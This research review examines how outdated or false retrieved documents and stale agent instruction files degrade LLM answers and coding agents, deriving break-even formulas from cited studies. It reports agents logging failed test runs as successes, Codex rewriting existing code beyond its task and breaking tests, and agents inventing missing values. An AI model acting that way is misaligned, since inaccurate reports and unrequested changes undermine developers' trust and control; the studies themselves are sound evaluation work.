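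In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) used the design closest to Ahmed and colleagues' and also recorded what each model could answer alone. They wrote true and false news-style passages for 1,827 questions about events from before the models' training cutoffs. In the basic prompt, they told the model to use both sources and, if they conflicted, to give the answer it believed correct. GPT-5.1 gave the planted false answer 43% of the time and o4-mini 34%. Three other models did so about 80% of the time.

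A second prompt told the model to check first whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and then to answer from it or abstain. This made things worse, raising GPT-5.1's rate to 75% and o4-mini's to 87%. The check covered relevance, completeness and internal consistency, and a well-written false passage meets all of those conditions, as does a well-written policy from three years ago. The prompt also made GPT-5.1 abstain more often when the passage was true, which cut its accuracy in those cases from 92% to 63%.

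A third prompt warned that the passage might mislead and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had lost under the checking prompt, and its accuracy with true passages stayed within a percentage point of its accuracy under the basic prompt. This is a good result for public facts the model has already learned.

### From public facts to company documents

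The remedy depends on the model having its own answer. Lai and Huang also asked about events after the training cutoffs, where models answered only 1–10% of questions correctly without a passage. Under the basic prompt, the models adopted 72–94% of the false answers. Questions about a company's refund limit or on-call contact are more like these than like questions about a well-known medical guideline. The poisoning rate is a poor measure of harm here because it counts only lost correct answers, and the models had very few to begin with. An outdated page can still do harm if it leads a model that would have said "I don't know" to give a confident wrong answer that nobody checks.

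The one-sentence documents leave out much of what a real page contains. A runbook may mention a retired tool or include a comment that the procedure has changed, which would help a careful model. It may also bury the one outdated step among twenty that still work. I expect these details to matter, but the experiment can't show whether they would help or hurt overall.

Short documents probably also make the results for current material look too good. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,709 real revisions to medical guidelines. They gave each model the old recommendation and supporting text from the new guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 14 models, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers and was clinically correct in 91.6%, but included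 every important part of the revision in only 77.9%. Common errors in a smaller model included leaving out a condition or applying the advice to the wrong patients. The study also tested models with only the old recommendation and with no guideline, but its main results don't compare accuracy between them.

Most of the detailed poisoning results come from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which date from 2024. Newer studies give little reason to think the problem has gone away, but they suggest that instructions now have more effect. When Jeripity Venkata told models to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false sentence 6–12% of the time, compared with 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3. A company using one of the first three models may therefore gain or lose more from a single line in its system prompt.

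None of these experiments let the model act, so they can't show how often an agent's other tools would expose the error in time.

The poisoning rate also applies only after a search has returned an outdated document. Every document in the poisoning tests was outdated, but a company's search may return mostly current pages that correct mistakes the model would otherwise make.

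## How much outdated material makes retrieval a net loss

Current documents correct some of a model's errors, but outdated ones lead it to wrong answers on some questions it would otherwise get right. The break-even share is the share of outdated documents at which these two effects cancel out. Above that share, the model would be right more often without retrieval.

### Deriving the break-even share

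Suppose the model gets one retrieved document with each question. The calculation needs four quantities:

- a is the model's accuracy without retrieval.
- c is the share of its errors that a current document repairs.
- p is the poisoning rate.
- s is the share of retrieved documents that are outdated.

Assume for now that current documents never break a correct answer and outdated ones never repair a wrong one. A current document then raises accuracy from a to a + (1 − a)c, and an outdated one lowers it to a − ap. Average accuracy with retrieval is

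a + (1 − s)(1 − a)c − s × ap

The second term is what current documents add, and the third is what outdated ones take away. Retrieval is a net loss when the third term is larger, which happens when

s > (1 − a)c / ((1 − a)c + ap)

The right-hand side is the break-even share. If the model follows current and outdated documents equally often, so that c = p, this share reduces to 1 − a, the model's error rate without retrieval. For example, a model that copies whatever it reads is as reliable as its documents, so retrieval helps only if the documents are wrong less often than the model would be without them.

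*The Cost of Context* (2026) defines a correction rate and a degradation rate against a no-retrieval baseline, which are close to c and p but allow for partly correct answers. *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) also subtracts a detriment from a benefit, but for each word or word fragment the model produces. The benefit grows as the retrieved text adds more to the model's knowledge, and the detriment grows as the text conflicts more strongly with that knowledge. Software can compare the two without knowing whether the text is right. But a new rule conflicts with an out-of-date model in much the same way as an old rule conflicts with an up-to-date one, so someone has to know the current answers to calculate the break-even share.

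### Break-even shares for the medical questions

The medical tests by Ahmed and colleagues provide a, c and p for four open models, but only a and p for GPT-5.5. The paper doesn't report break-even shares, so we calculated those below from its counts.

Llama-8B answered 56 of the 87 questions correctly without documents, so a is 0.644. Outdated documents made 37 of those 56 answers wrong, so p is 0.661. Current documents corrected 32 of 33 errors, so c is 0.97. The gain term (1 − a)c is 0.346 and the loss term ap is 0.425. The break-even share of outdated documents is therefore 0.346 / 0.771, or about 45%.

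If 56 of 87 answers were right, 31 were wrong, but 33 errors were recorded in the test with current documents. The baseline answers or their labels probably differed slightly between the two tests. Starting from 33 errors would raise the break-even share to about 47%, so the discrepancy matters little.

GPT-5.5 answered 83 questions correctly, and outdated documents made 74 of those answers wrong. Assuming a total of 87 questions, the full set, a is 0.954 and p is 0.892. Ahmed and colleagues did not report a test of GPT-5.5 with current documents, so this estimate uses Llama-8B's value for c. The gain term is then 0.045 and the loss term is 0.851, which puts the break-even share at about 5%.

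| Model | Right without documents, of 87 | Repaired by current documents | Broken by outdated documents | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 51 | 35 | 39 | 47% |
| Llama-8B | 56 | about 30 | 37 | 45% |
| Qwen-72B | 55 | 32 | 47 | 41% |
| Llama-70B | 64 | 23 | 58 | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | about 4 (borrowed rate) | 74 | 5% |

The borrowed value makes little difference, because GPT-5.5 left only four errors to repair. The break-even share would be 5.1% if current documents repaired all four and 2.6% if they repaired two. The number of errors matters more, since with eight errors and the same poisoning rate, the break-even share would be about 10%. The 5% figure is therefore good evidence that the tolerance for outdated material is small, but not of its exact size.

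Retrieval becomes a net loss at a lower share of outdated documents for GPT-5.5 than for Llama-8B, because GPT-5.5 answers more questions correctly without documents. A current document usually adds nothing new, while an outdated one can make a correct answer wrong. For GPT-5.5, one outdated document cancels the benefit of about 19 current ones, compared with about 1.2 for Llama-8B. If 5% of the documents were outdated, both models would be right about 95% of the time, although GPT-5.5 is 31 points more accurate without documents. Most of that advantage disappears because GPT-5.5 follows the documents so readily.

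Greater resistance to outdated documents would raise the break-even share. If GPT-5.5 lost only 26% of its correct medical answers, as it did in law, its break-even share would be about 15%. But a warning in the prompt may also make a model less willing to follow current documents. For Llama-8B, the neutral prompt cut the poisoning rate to 30%. If current documents still repaired 97% of errors under that prompt, the break-even share would rise to 64%. If the repair rate fell in the same proportion as the poisoning rate, the break-even share would stay at 45%. Without a measured repair rate for the neutral prompt, either is possible.

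These shares describe the documents a search returns for questions about rules that have changed, so we can infer little from them about how much of a whole wiki can be out of date. Most pages describe rules that haven't changed, and a search of a wiki in which 1% of pages are outdated could still return an old page for half the questions about recent changes. In Murshed's test, similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of questions. If a company's search did as badly on questions like the medical ones, and the model saw only the top result, retrieval would be a net loss on those questions for every model in the table.

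### When current documents also do harm

The first assumption was that current documents never break a correct answer. That held in the medical tests, but their one-sentence documents stated the answer directly. To allow for such harm, let h be the share of correct answers that a current document breaks. The net gain from a current document is then

g = (1 − a)c − ah

and the break-even share is g / (g + ap). If g is zero or negative, there is no break-even share, because retrieval fails to improve accuracy even when every document is current.

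Retrieval can quickly become a net loss for a strong model. If correct documents harmed GPT-5.5's answers at the 5.5% rate found in *Time Present and Time Past*, the model would lose about five of its medical answers and gain at most four.

The six-point drop with clean passages in Fasolino's test, under different instructions, is a small example of retrieval doing harm without false or outdated text. The model failed on eight questions that it could answer from memory, and in all eight cases the search had missed the relevant passage. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers without retrieved passages but replied "Not enough information" with them.

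Fasolino's tampering test also shows that the poisoning rate p clearly depends on how much of the retrieved set is wrong, so using a single rate is a simplification when a search returns several documents. Among answers that were right with clean passages, 36% became wrong or turned into refusals when one of the three passages was altered, 54% when two were, and 72% when all three were. Many of these were refusals, and the model repeated an altered fact in no more than 24% of runs at any level. The test was small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

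Newer models can also do worse with retrieval. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) tested a research assistant on 199 questions about biology papers, all of which were in its collection. Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, answered 38.7% correctly on its own and 21.1% when given the five highest-ranked documents from a search. Its accuracy fell mainly because it declined to answer 50% of the questions with retrieval, compared with 4% without it. When it did answer, it was right about as often (42% with retrieval, 40% without). The accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 40.7% to 10.1%, mostly because it stopped without answering 162 of the 199 questions.

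The same collection was very useful when the model could work as an agent. When it could search repeatedly and read whole papers, Qwen3.8 reached 66.3% without web access and 87.4% with it. Much of the harm in the one-shot test therefore came from limiting the model to a fixed set of documents. An agent that can open another page may have a lower h than a question-answering system using the same wiki.

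The broadest evidence of harm comes from medicine. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with four search methods and four document collections, ranging from research abstracts to Yahoo Answers. On multiple-choice questions, Mistral-7B scored 75.7% without retrieval and between 68.6% and 72.3% with it, depending on the collection. The other two small models also scored lower with every collection. Qwen-72B lost one or two points, while the change for Llama-70B ranged from a four-point loss to a half-point gain. The study doesn't separate current from outdated documents, so outdated medical advice may account for some of the losses.

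Irrelevant text can also greatly reduce accuracy. Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected 100 research questions for which another model judged that every search method had found enough information. Llama-70B's accuracy was 41% without retrieval and 66% with the documents one of those methods found. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, its accuracy fell to 26%. Qwen-72B's accuracy did not improve even with the relevant documents alone. Before blaming outdated pages for a failure, a company should check whether its search is also returning many irrelevant pages.

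### When retrieval is clearly worth having

These losses mostly involve questions the models could often answer without retrieval. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested the opposite case with 115 questions about German laws that changed after the models' training cutoffs. In one example, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024, the objection had to be in writing with a handwritten signature, but since January 2025 an email has been enough.

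| Model | No retrieval | Web search | Curated collection of laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.4% | 63.5% | 83.5–87.0% |

The percentages are the share of answers with a fully correct legal outcome. The curated system kept s close to zero by taking the date from the question and searching only the versions of each law in force on that date. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for some of their questions, accuracy dropped substantially.

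The scores without retrieval may overstate the models' legal ability, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and a model can get the outcome right by luck. None of the answers without retrieval had fully correct legal reasoning. For Claude, however, the baseline may be unfairly low. The models were instructed to rely only on the legal texts provided, but this condition provided none, and Claude declined 22 questions. ChatGPT-5.1 declined none, so refusals can't explain its gain of more than 43 points.

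With a gain this large, retrieval can still help when much of the material is outdated. The study doesn't report how often outdated provisions lead to wrong answers, but in the worst case they always would. ChatGPT-5.1's accuracy would then be (1 − s) × 83.5%, where s is the share of retrieved provisions that are outdated. That stays above the 40% it scored without retrieval until s reaches about 52%. The same calculation gives about 62% for the small model in *CUE-R*, which scored 0.58 with retrieval and 0.22 without.

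A company that judges by its accuracy on internal questions may worry too little about outdated copies of well-known public rules. It could sometimes turn retrieval off for those rules and lose little, but if a law changed last month, it is better to fix the collection.

### Private facts and the cost of a wrong action

For a company's private facts, a is close to zero. The formula then gives a break-even share close to 100%, because accuracy that starts near zero can't fall much. Outdated documents may even help, contrary to the second assumption, that they repair no errors. For example, a runbook that is mostly still correct could be much better than nothing.

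But accuracy counts a wrong answer and "I don't know" as equally bad. An agent without the refund policy might ask a person, whereas an agent given last year's policy might pay out the wrong amount.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested a close analogue of this on three small models, which were prompted to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When no passage contained the answer, the models answered at most 3% of questions. When one passage contained a planted wrong answer, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name or number and only 3% were correct. The models were small and the questions were about public facts, so a newer agent may do better, but the planted passage caused these models to answer incorrectly many questions they would otherwise have declined.

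Setiawan's prompt covered only missing information. The checking prompt that backfired in Lai and Huang's study had the same weakness. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even an incorrect one.

If a document is removed, an agent may go back to declining the question. Fischer and colleagues removed the source papers for 50 questions from their collection and turned off web access. Qwen3.8, working as an agent, had answered 27 of the questions correctly with the papers available. Without them, it declined 24 of those 27 and answered only one incorrectly. Their system lets the agent report explicitly that a source is missing, an option many company assistants may lack.

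A simple score can include the cost of errors. Give the agent 1 point for a right action, −L for a wrong one and 0 for asking a person. Suppose that it always asks when it has no document, acts correctly on every current document and acts wrongly on every outdated one. Its average score with retrieval is

(1 − s) − sL

This falls below zero, the score for always asking, when s exceeds 1/(1 + L).

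For example, a right action might save an engineer ten minutes compared with answering the agent's question, while a wrong one takes ninety minutes to clean up. L is then 9, and the break-even share is 10%. Over 100 tasks with 10 outdated documents, the agent gains 90 points and loses 90. With 5 outdated documents it has a net gain of 50 points, and with 20 it has a net loss of 100. If L were 99, as it might be for deleting customer data, the break-even share would be 1%.

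The same threshold appears in work on when models should admit ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. A penalty of 9 makes the threshold 90%, so an agent should act on a document only if it is more than 90% sure that doing so is right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule and notes that the rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it knows its real chance of being right. An agent with an undated refund policy may have no good basis for choosing between 70% and 99%.

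The size of L matters only when the agent can ask for help. If the agent always acts, with or without documents, each extra error loses 1 + L points and each extra success gains the same amount, so the break-even share is the one from the accuracy formula. If a company never lets its agent ask for help, removing outdated pages reduces the harm from them only if the agent is more often right without them.

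Scoring errors and refusals separately can also make retrieval look better. In the one-shot test by Fischer and colleagues, the retrieved documents cut Qwen3.8's correct answers by 17.6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 28.2. The model therefore scores higher with the documents if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.62 times the reward for a correct one. When the penalty equals the reward (L = 1), however, it scores below zero with or without the documents, and would do better by declining every question.

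For agents, L should be the average loss over all the wrong actions they attempt. Some will fail harmlessly, for instance because an old command no longer exists, and the agent can then look for the right one. If half of the wrong actions cause no loss and the rest each cause a loss of 9, the average loss is 4.5 and the break-even share rises from 10% to 18%. Measuring how often agents recover like this requires trials in which they can act, such as those with outdated instruction files.

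## Experiments with outdated instruction files for coding agents

Researchers can change one line of an instruction file, give a coding agent the same bug in the same code, and record every command it runs. They can also delete the line or the whole file to get a no-retrieval baseline. To judge how much harm an outdated file does, they first need to know how much a correct file helps, which seems to be surprisingly little for many coding tasks.

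### What a correct file is worth

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent tried each task with no file, with the developers' file and with a file written by its own model. Average success was 2.4% higher with the developers' files than with none, and 2% lower with the generated ones. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and p = 0.37). An earlier version's abstract stated that such files tend to reduce success, but the latest version omits that claim.

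The files changed how the agents worked. With the developers' files, agents ran more tests, read more of the code and took about three more steps per task. The cost of a task, added up over the four agents, rose from $1.84 to $2.18. Descriptions of the project's layout did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner, but agents followed specific instructions closely. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Agents that follow correct instructions this closely will probably follow outdated ones too.

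Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no clear effect on success either. Claude Code and Codex worked on tasks from three projects with no context file, with the file in every prompt, or with a set of pages they could open when they chose. Across 288 scored runs, Claude Code passed the hidden tests 53.3% of the time with neither the file nor the pages, and 55.6% of the time with each. Codex passed 58.8% of the time with neither, 56.9% with the file and 52.9% with the pages. The study could easily have missed a useful effect, because Khatri's simulation showed that a test of this size would detect even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time.

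Khatri also examined runs that had failed only a few tests. In one, the agent built the requested optimization but introduced a bug into it. In another, it chose the wrong approach to refreshing a login token. General notes about the project would not have prevented either mistake.

One line in these files did seem to save time. The opshin project's file contains a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per run with the file and 3.67 times without it, and runs with the file were about ten minutes shorter on average. This comes from a handful of tasks that Khatri looked at after the main analysis, so it is only suggestive.

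Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found larger savings in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They had Codex redo 124 code changes of up to 100 lines each, with and without the project's file. The median run took 70 seconds with the file and 99 without it. They did not measure whether the changes were correct. It isn't clear why their agent became faster while Gloaguen and colleagues' agents became more expensive. Lulla and colleagues used only small changes and only files that described the project's structure and conventions, and a file may save the most searching under those conditions.

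Correct instruction files probably make little difference to success because an agent can find most of their content in the code. A missing fact matters much more when the agent has no other way to learn it. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) built tasks with eight groups of files, where each group depended on a number stored in one place. Agents passed all 32 tests when all eight numbers were available. Removing a number made exactly the four tests that depended on it fail, so the median number of tests passed fell to 16 with four numbers missing and to zero with all eight missing.

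When numbers were missing, some agents said so and others guessed. In all 8 trials, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked. Claude Sonnet did so in 2 of 8, and GPT-5 in Codex in none of 8. How much harm an outdated document can do therefore depends on the model, since a wrong number does less damage if the agent would have made up a number anyway.

### Three real outdated lines

Mehtiyev and colleagues tested single outdated lines in otherwise unchanged instruction files. They used the pyflow test command described earlier and two similar lines from other open-source projects. All three had been correct until the maintainers moved some code:

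- The file for pyflow gives the command `pytest tests/ifds`, but the tests are now in `tests/analysis/ifds`.
- The file for cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, gives the old location of some interface code.
- The file for aghub lists the steps for adding a component and places the new code in a folder that no longer exists.

The researchers prepared 22 tasks, mostly small bugs planted in the projects' own code. They ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on each task with the line left outdated, corrected or removed, and repeated each combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs. The prompt contained only a bug report, so the agents saw the line only because Claude Code loads the file automatically. The runs with the line removed are the no-retrieval baseline for that line, although the rest of the file stayed in place.

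| Line | Version | Runs that used the old path | Bugs fixed | Sonnet's tool calls | Haiku's tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | Outdated | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| | Corrected | 0 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 5.8 | 18.2 |
| | Removed | 1 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.8 | 14.0 |
| Code location (cog) | Outdated | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| | Corrected | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
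| | Removed | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Procedure (aghub) | Outdated | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.9 | 12.4 |
| | Corrected | 0 of 80 | 77 of 80 | 6.8 | 11.2 |
| | Removed | 20 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 7.8 | 10.5 |

Tool-call counts are per-task medians, averaged across tasks. Agents fixed nearly every bug whichever version of the line they had, so measuring only success would have shown no effect.

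With the outdated test command, Sonnet needed two more calls per run than with the corrected one, about a third more. But it needed just as many with no command at all, so by this measure the outdated line was no worse than nothing. The correct line saved Sonnet from having to work out how to run the tests, and that benefit disappeared once the line went out of date. Sonnet used 195,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run with the outdated line, 152,000 with the corrected one and 222,000 with none, which fits this explanation.

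These differences in effort are less certain than the figures on use of the old path. Sonnet's median was higher with the outdated command than with the corrected one in seven of the eight tasks, but Mehtiyev and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because it isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference in tokens is not statistically significant either. Haiku's runs varied too much to tell from its averages whether the outdated command affected its effort.

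On one of the bugs, for example, the extra calls came from checking the fix. Sonnet found and fixed the bug with the same search, read and edit in all three versions. With the corrected command, it then checked the fix in one call. With no command, it needed two, because its first guess at how to run the tests hit an unrelated error. With the outdated command, it needed three, and the first of those ran no tests.

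### A failed test run that looked successful

The outdated command also led Claude Code to record failed test runs as successes, a harm that the number of calls doesn't capture. Because the old test folder was gone, the test program found nothing to run and exited with an error. But the agents had passed its output through a second command, such as `tail`, to shorten it. By default, the shell reports only whether the last command in such a chain succeeded, so it reported the second command's success instead of the test program's error.

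This happened at least once in 64 of the 80 runs with the outdated command, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as errors. The first check of the finished fix tested nothing in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with that command, compared with none of its 40 runs with the corrected one. With the command removed, the two models touched the old folder in only 1 of 80 runs, so this false success must have been very rare, and in this respect the outdated line was worse than no line.

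The old command did little damage because the agents usually noticed that no tests had run. In 76 of the 78 runs that used it, the agent later ran tests from another location. Still, the failure was harder to notice than it should have been. Sonnet's output still contained a message that the folder was missing, but Haiku's command discarded error messages in 16 of its 38 runs. The shell setting pipefail would have preserved the failure in the chained commands, although Mehtiyev and colleagues did not test it.

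### When agents use an outdated line

Agents used an outdated line mainly when their tasks involved what the line described. Every pyflow task ended with running tests, so nearly every run used the outdated command. No cog task required the file at the old location. The agents found the right code within two calls, and none looked for the old file. The outdated location was irrelevant to these bugs, so this result doesn't show that outdated code locations are harmless in general.

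The aghub tasks fall in between. When the bug report mentioned only a general area of the program, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function and the function's current module, they still did so in 16 of 40, and 12 of those 16 runs were Sonnet's. More specific information in the request doesn't reliably keep agents from following an outdated line in the instruction file.

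With the aghub line removed, the agent still tried the old folder in 20 of 80 runs, apparently because the layout of the remaining code suggested that such a folder existed. Only the corrected line prevented this in every run, so maintainers who know the new location should correct the line rather than just delete it.

Agents recovered well from the outdated lines but didn't correct them. In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent reached the right place, typically within two calls and usually by searching the project. Only 21 of the 133 final reports mentioned the mismatch, and none recommended correcting the file. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs.

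This was reasonable, since the task was to fix a bug, not to maintain the documentation. But the next session loads the same outdated line. If a team ran 1,000 sessions like Sonnet's on pyflow, the agent would make about 2,000 tool calls that a one-line correction would have prevented. The maintainers would probably not notice, because the bugs would still get fixed.

### Instruction files that contradict the code

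Xu and Wu tested a different kind of outdated line, a coding convention, which is a team's choice between ways of writing code that may all work. They built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code followed one set of conventions and the instruction file prescribed another. In one project, the file prescribed `print` for status messages, while every existing module used Python's logging system.

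The agents had to add a feature to each project that required four or five such choices. For each of the 16 kinds of choice, Xu and Wu also built projects with the two conventions swapped, so that a model's own preference for one style could not explain the results. Claude Code ran with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol.

The agents followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the existing code in only 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of its 80 final replies, but in those runs it still followed the file in 86% of its choices. It followed the file less than half the time for only two kinds of choice, how to store money and how to handle configuration. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies.

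Besides following the file in its new code, Codex rewrote existing code to match it in 20 of its 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines from 9 files. Xu and Wu then restored and ran the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, Codex had replaced a set of named constants called `Column` with plain strings, as the file prescribed, so the tests could no longer import `Column`. This is more serious than a few wasted calls because the code had worked before the agent started.

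The runs described so far, 80 per agent, used the conflicting file alone. In the other 80 per agent, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code whenever documentation and code disagreed, and to list every disagreement in its final reply. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices and never rewrote existing code. The tests passed in all 160 of these runs, compared with 89.4% of runs without the sentence. Every final reply also listed conflicts, which would give a team the warning that was usually missing in Mehtiyev and colleagues' runs.

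Xu and Wu did not test agents without an instruction file. Their experiment shows that agents usually follow an instruction file that conflicts with the code, but not how often they would have matched the code without it. Codex probably wouldn't have rewritten nine files if it had received only the feature request, since the request didn't mention conventions, but nobody measured this.

The added sentence is also good advice only when the code is the better guide. These projects were designed that way, but the code would not be the better guide in the project described earlier, whose developers were removing a library that their code still used.

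### A wrong standard compared with no standard

Mohammadi and colleagues ran the comparison that Xu and Wu's experiment lacks. They wrote programming tasks involving ten choices, each with a better and a worse option. One choice was how to store amounts of money. Programmers often use whole cents because computers make small errors with decimal fractions (in Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004).

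The existing code used the better form of each choice. A file called STYLE.md either matched the code, prescribed the worse form, or was absent. Each condition had ten trials of twelve tasks.

| STYLE.md | Decisions scored | Written the better way |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| Absent | 1,065 | 33% |
| Prescribed the worse form | 1,195 | 0% |

This is good evidence that a wrong file can be worse than no file, and the result was the same in all ten trials with the wrong standard. Agents that had good examples but no written rule (the middle row) chose the better form only a third of the time. Compared with that baseline, a correct standard raised the rate by 67 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 33.

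In an earlier version of the baseline condition, which had no standard, the prompts still told the agents to reread STYLE.md, so the trials measured how agents react to a missing file. Mohammadi and colleagues rebuilt the condition and reported only the new runs.

They conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. That holds for a file like the one they tested, whose rules were all wrong, but most real files mix right and wrong rules. The break-even formula from the previous section also applies to rules instead of documents. Here a is 0.33, and c and p are both 1 because the agents always did what the file prescribed, so the break-even share is 1 − a, or 67%.

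Suppose that one of ten rules in a file is outdated and each rule governs one decision. The agent makes nine good decisions with the file and about three without it, so deleting the whole file would do far more harm than the outdated rule does. Deleting only that rule would be slightly better than leaving it, and correcting it would be better still.

This calculation assumes that one bad rule doesn't change how the agent treats the others. A related test by Mohammadi and colleagues supports that assumption. When the existing code contradicted four of the ten rules in the file, the agents still followed those four as well as the other six.

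The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, although an outdated rule about storing amounts of money could produce wrong invoices, which is worse than the nuisance of an outdated rule about naming functions. The test also used invented wrong rules that nobody had ever followed in that code, as a stand-in for rules that were once correct.

### Why errors help agents recover

The outdated path in pyflow led Sonnet to make about two extra calls, whereas the wrong rules in STYLE.md changed every decision they covered. The most likely explanation is that agents get clearer feedback about a wrong path. An agent that tries to open a folder that doesn't exist gets an error and can search for the right one. But if it stores money as a decimal fraction, the code runs and the tests may well pass. The only sign of trouble is that the older code looks different, and agents mostly follow the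 file when the two disagree.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested the effect of feedback more directly, although not with outdated documents. Kraishan interfered once with a tool while an agent was doing a multi-step task such as booking travel or managing files. Agents recognized that something was wrong 91.3% of the time after an explicit error message, but only 58.8% of the time after a plausible but wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly, so some of the apparent detections may have been false alarms.

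Telling agents to check every result didn't help. When Kraishan gave this instruction to two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, their detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Newer models may do better, but an outdated convention is even harder to notice than a wrong number, because code that follows it can work exactly as intended.

Agents that notice an error don't always recover from it. When a tool that the task needed was unavailable, Kraishan's agents noticed in 91.2% of trials but ended in the expected state in only 39.9%. Without any fault, two runs of the same task matched each other 63.3% of the time. If a runbook depends on a retired tool, the agent would similarly learn at once that the instruction was wrong, but it might not find another way to do the job. Mehtiyev and colleagues' agents had an easier problem because the folder they needed still existed elsewhere in the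 project.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how recovery from errors relates to success, based on 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Recovery can't explain the whole difference, because hard tasks probably cause both more lasting errors and more failures. Still, the low figure for partial recovery is a reason not to assume that an agent will complete a long procedure because it got past one outdated step.

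Agents also seem to get better at handling repeated errors within a run. In the same study, they recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type as an earlier one, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. An agent that has met one dead path may therefore handle the next one better, but that experience is lost when the session ends unless the agent saves it or somebody corrects the file.

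Some outdated instructions produce no error even though they are about commands rather than style. If opshin's developers made their tests much faster but left the old warning in the file, agents would probably keep avoiding the full set and so test less than they could.

An outdated command that still works could do more damage than one that fails. Mehtiyev and colleagues chose only lines whose old path had stopped working, so every line they tested could produce an error. But an old deployment script might stay on a server for months after being replaced and still send code to the old machines. An agent that ran it would see a success message. None of these experiments included such a command, so their high recovery rates may not apply to it.

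## Documentation and skills written for another version

A page written for another version can be right for one server and wrong for the next, unlike a test command that no longer works, which fails for every developer on a project. An agent therefore needs to know which release is installed and which release the page describes.

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, describe a case where this information was hard to find. The task was to compute I₀(x), a modified Bessel function, with the machine-learning library PyTorch. The installed release, PyTorch 1.10, provides the function as `torch.special.i0`. Programs using a release that predates the `torch.special` module need another library's function, such as SciPy's `scipy.special.i0`. The coding assistant Zencoder searched the web several times but found nothing confirming that release 1.10 had the function, so it wrote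 its own version.

For large x, that version used the approximation

I₀(x) ≈ eˣ / √(2πx)

which leaves out some correction terms. At x = 20 the result is about 0.6% too low, and the test allowed an error of only about 0.001%.

Calling SciPy would have passed that test, because the test used SciPy's function to compute the expected values. An assistant that can run code could also have checked in one line whether the installed PyTorch contained `torch.special.i0`. There was no run without web search for comparison, so the search may have done no harm. But the assistant needed a fact about one old release, and several searches didn't supply it.

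### What version-specific documentation is worth

The benchmark contains 328 short Python problems, each tied to a particular release of one of 26 libraries. Most of the models had probably seen these releases in training, so the main difficulty is matching the code to the right release. In one problem, GPT-4o mini used the `bw` argument to draw a plot with the Seaborn library, but the release named in the task had replaced `bw` with two other arguments.

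Misra and colleagues indexed the relevant documentation pages and gave each model the three best matches. In a separate experiment without documentation, they let models revise failed code after seeing the error message from one test. The table shows the percentage of problems where the code passed a separate set of hidden tests.

| Model | No documentation | Three retrieved pages | Error message, no documentation |
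|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 52.1 | 64.9 |
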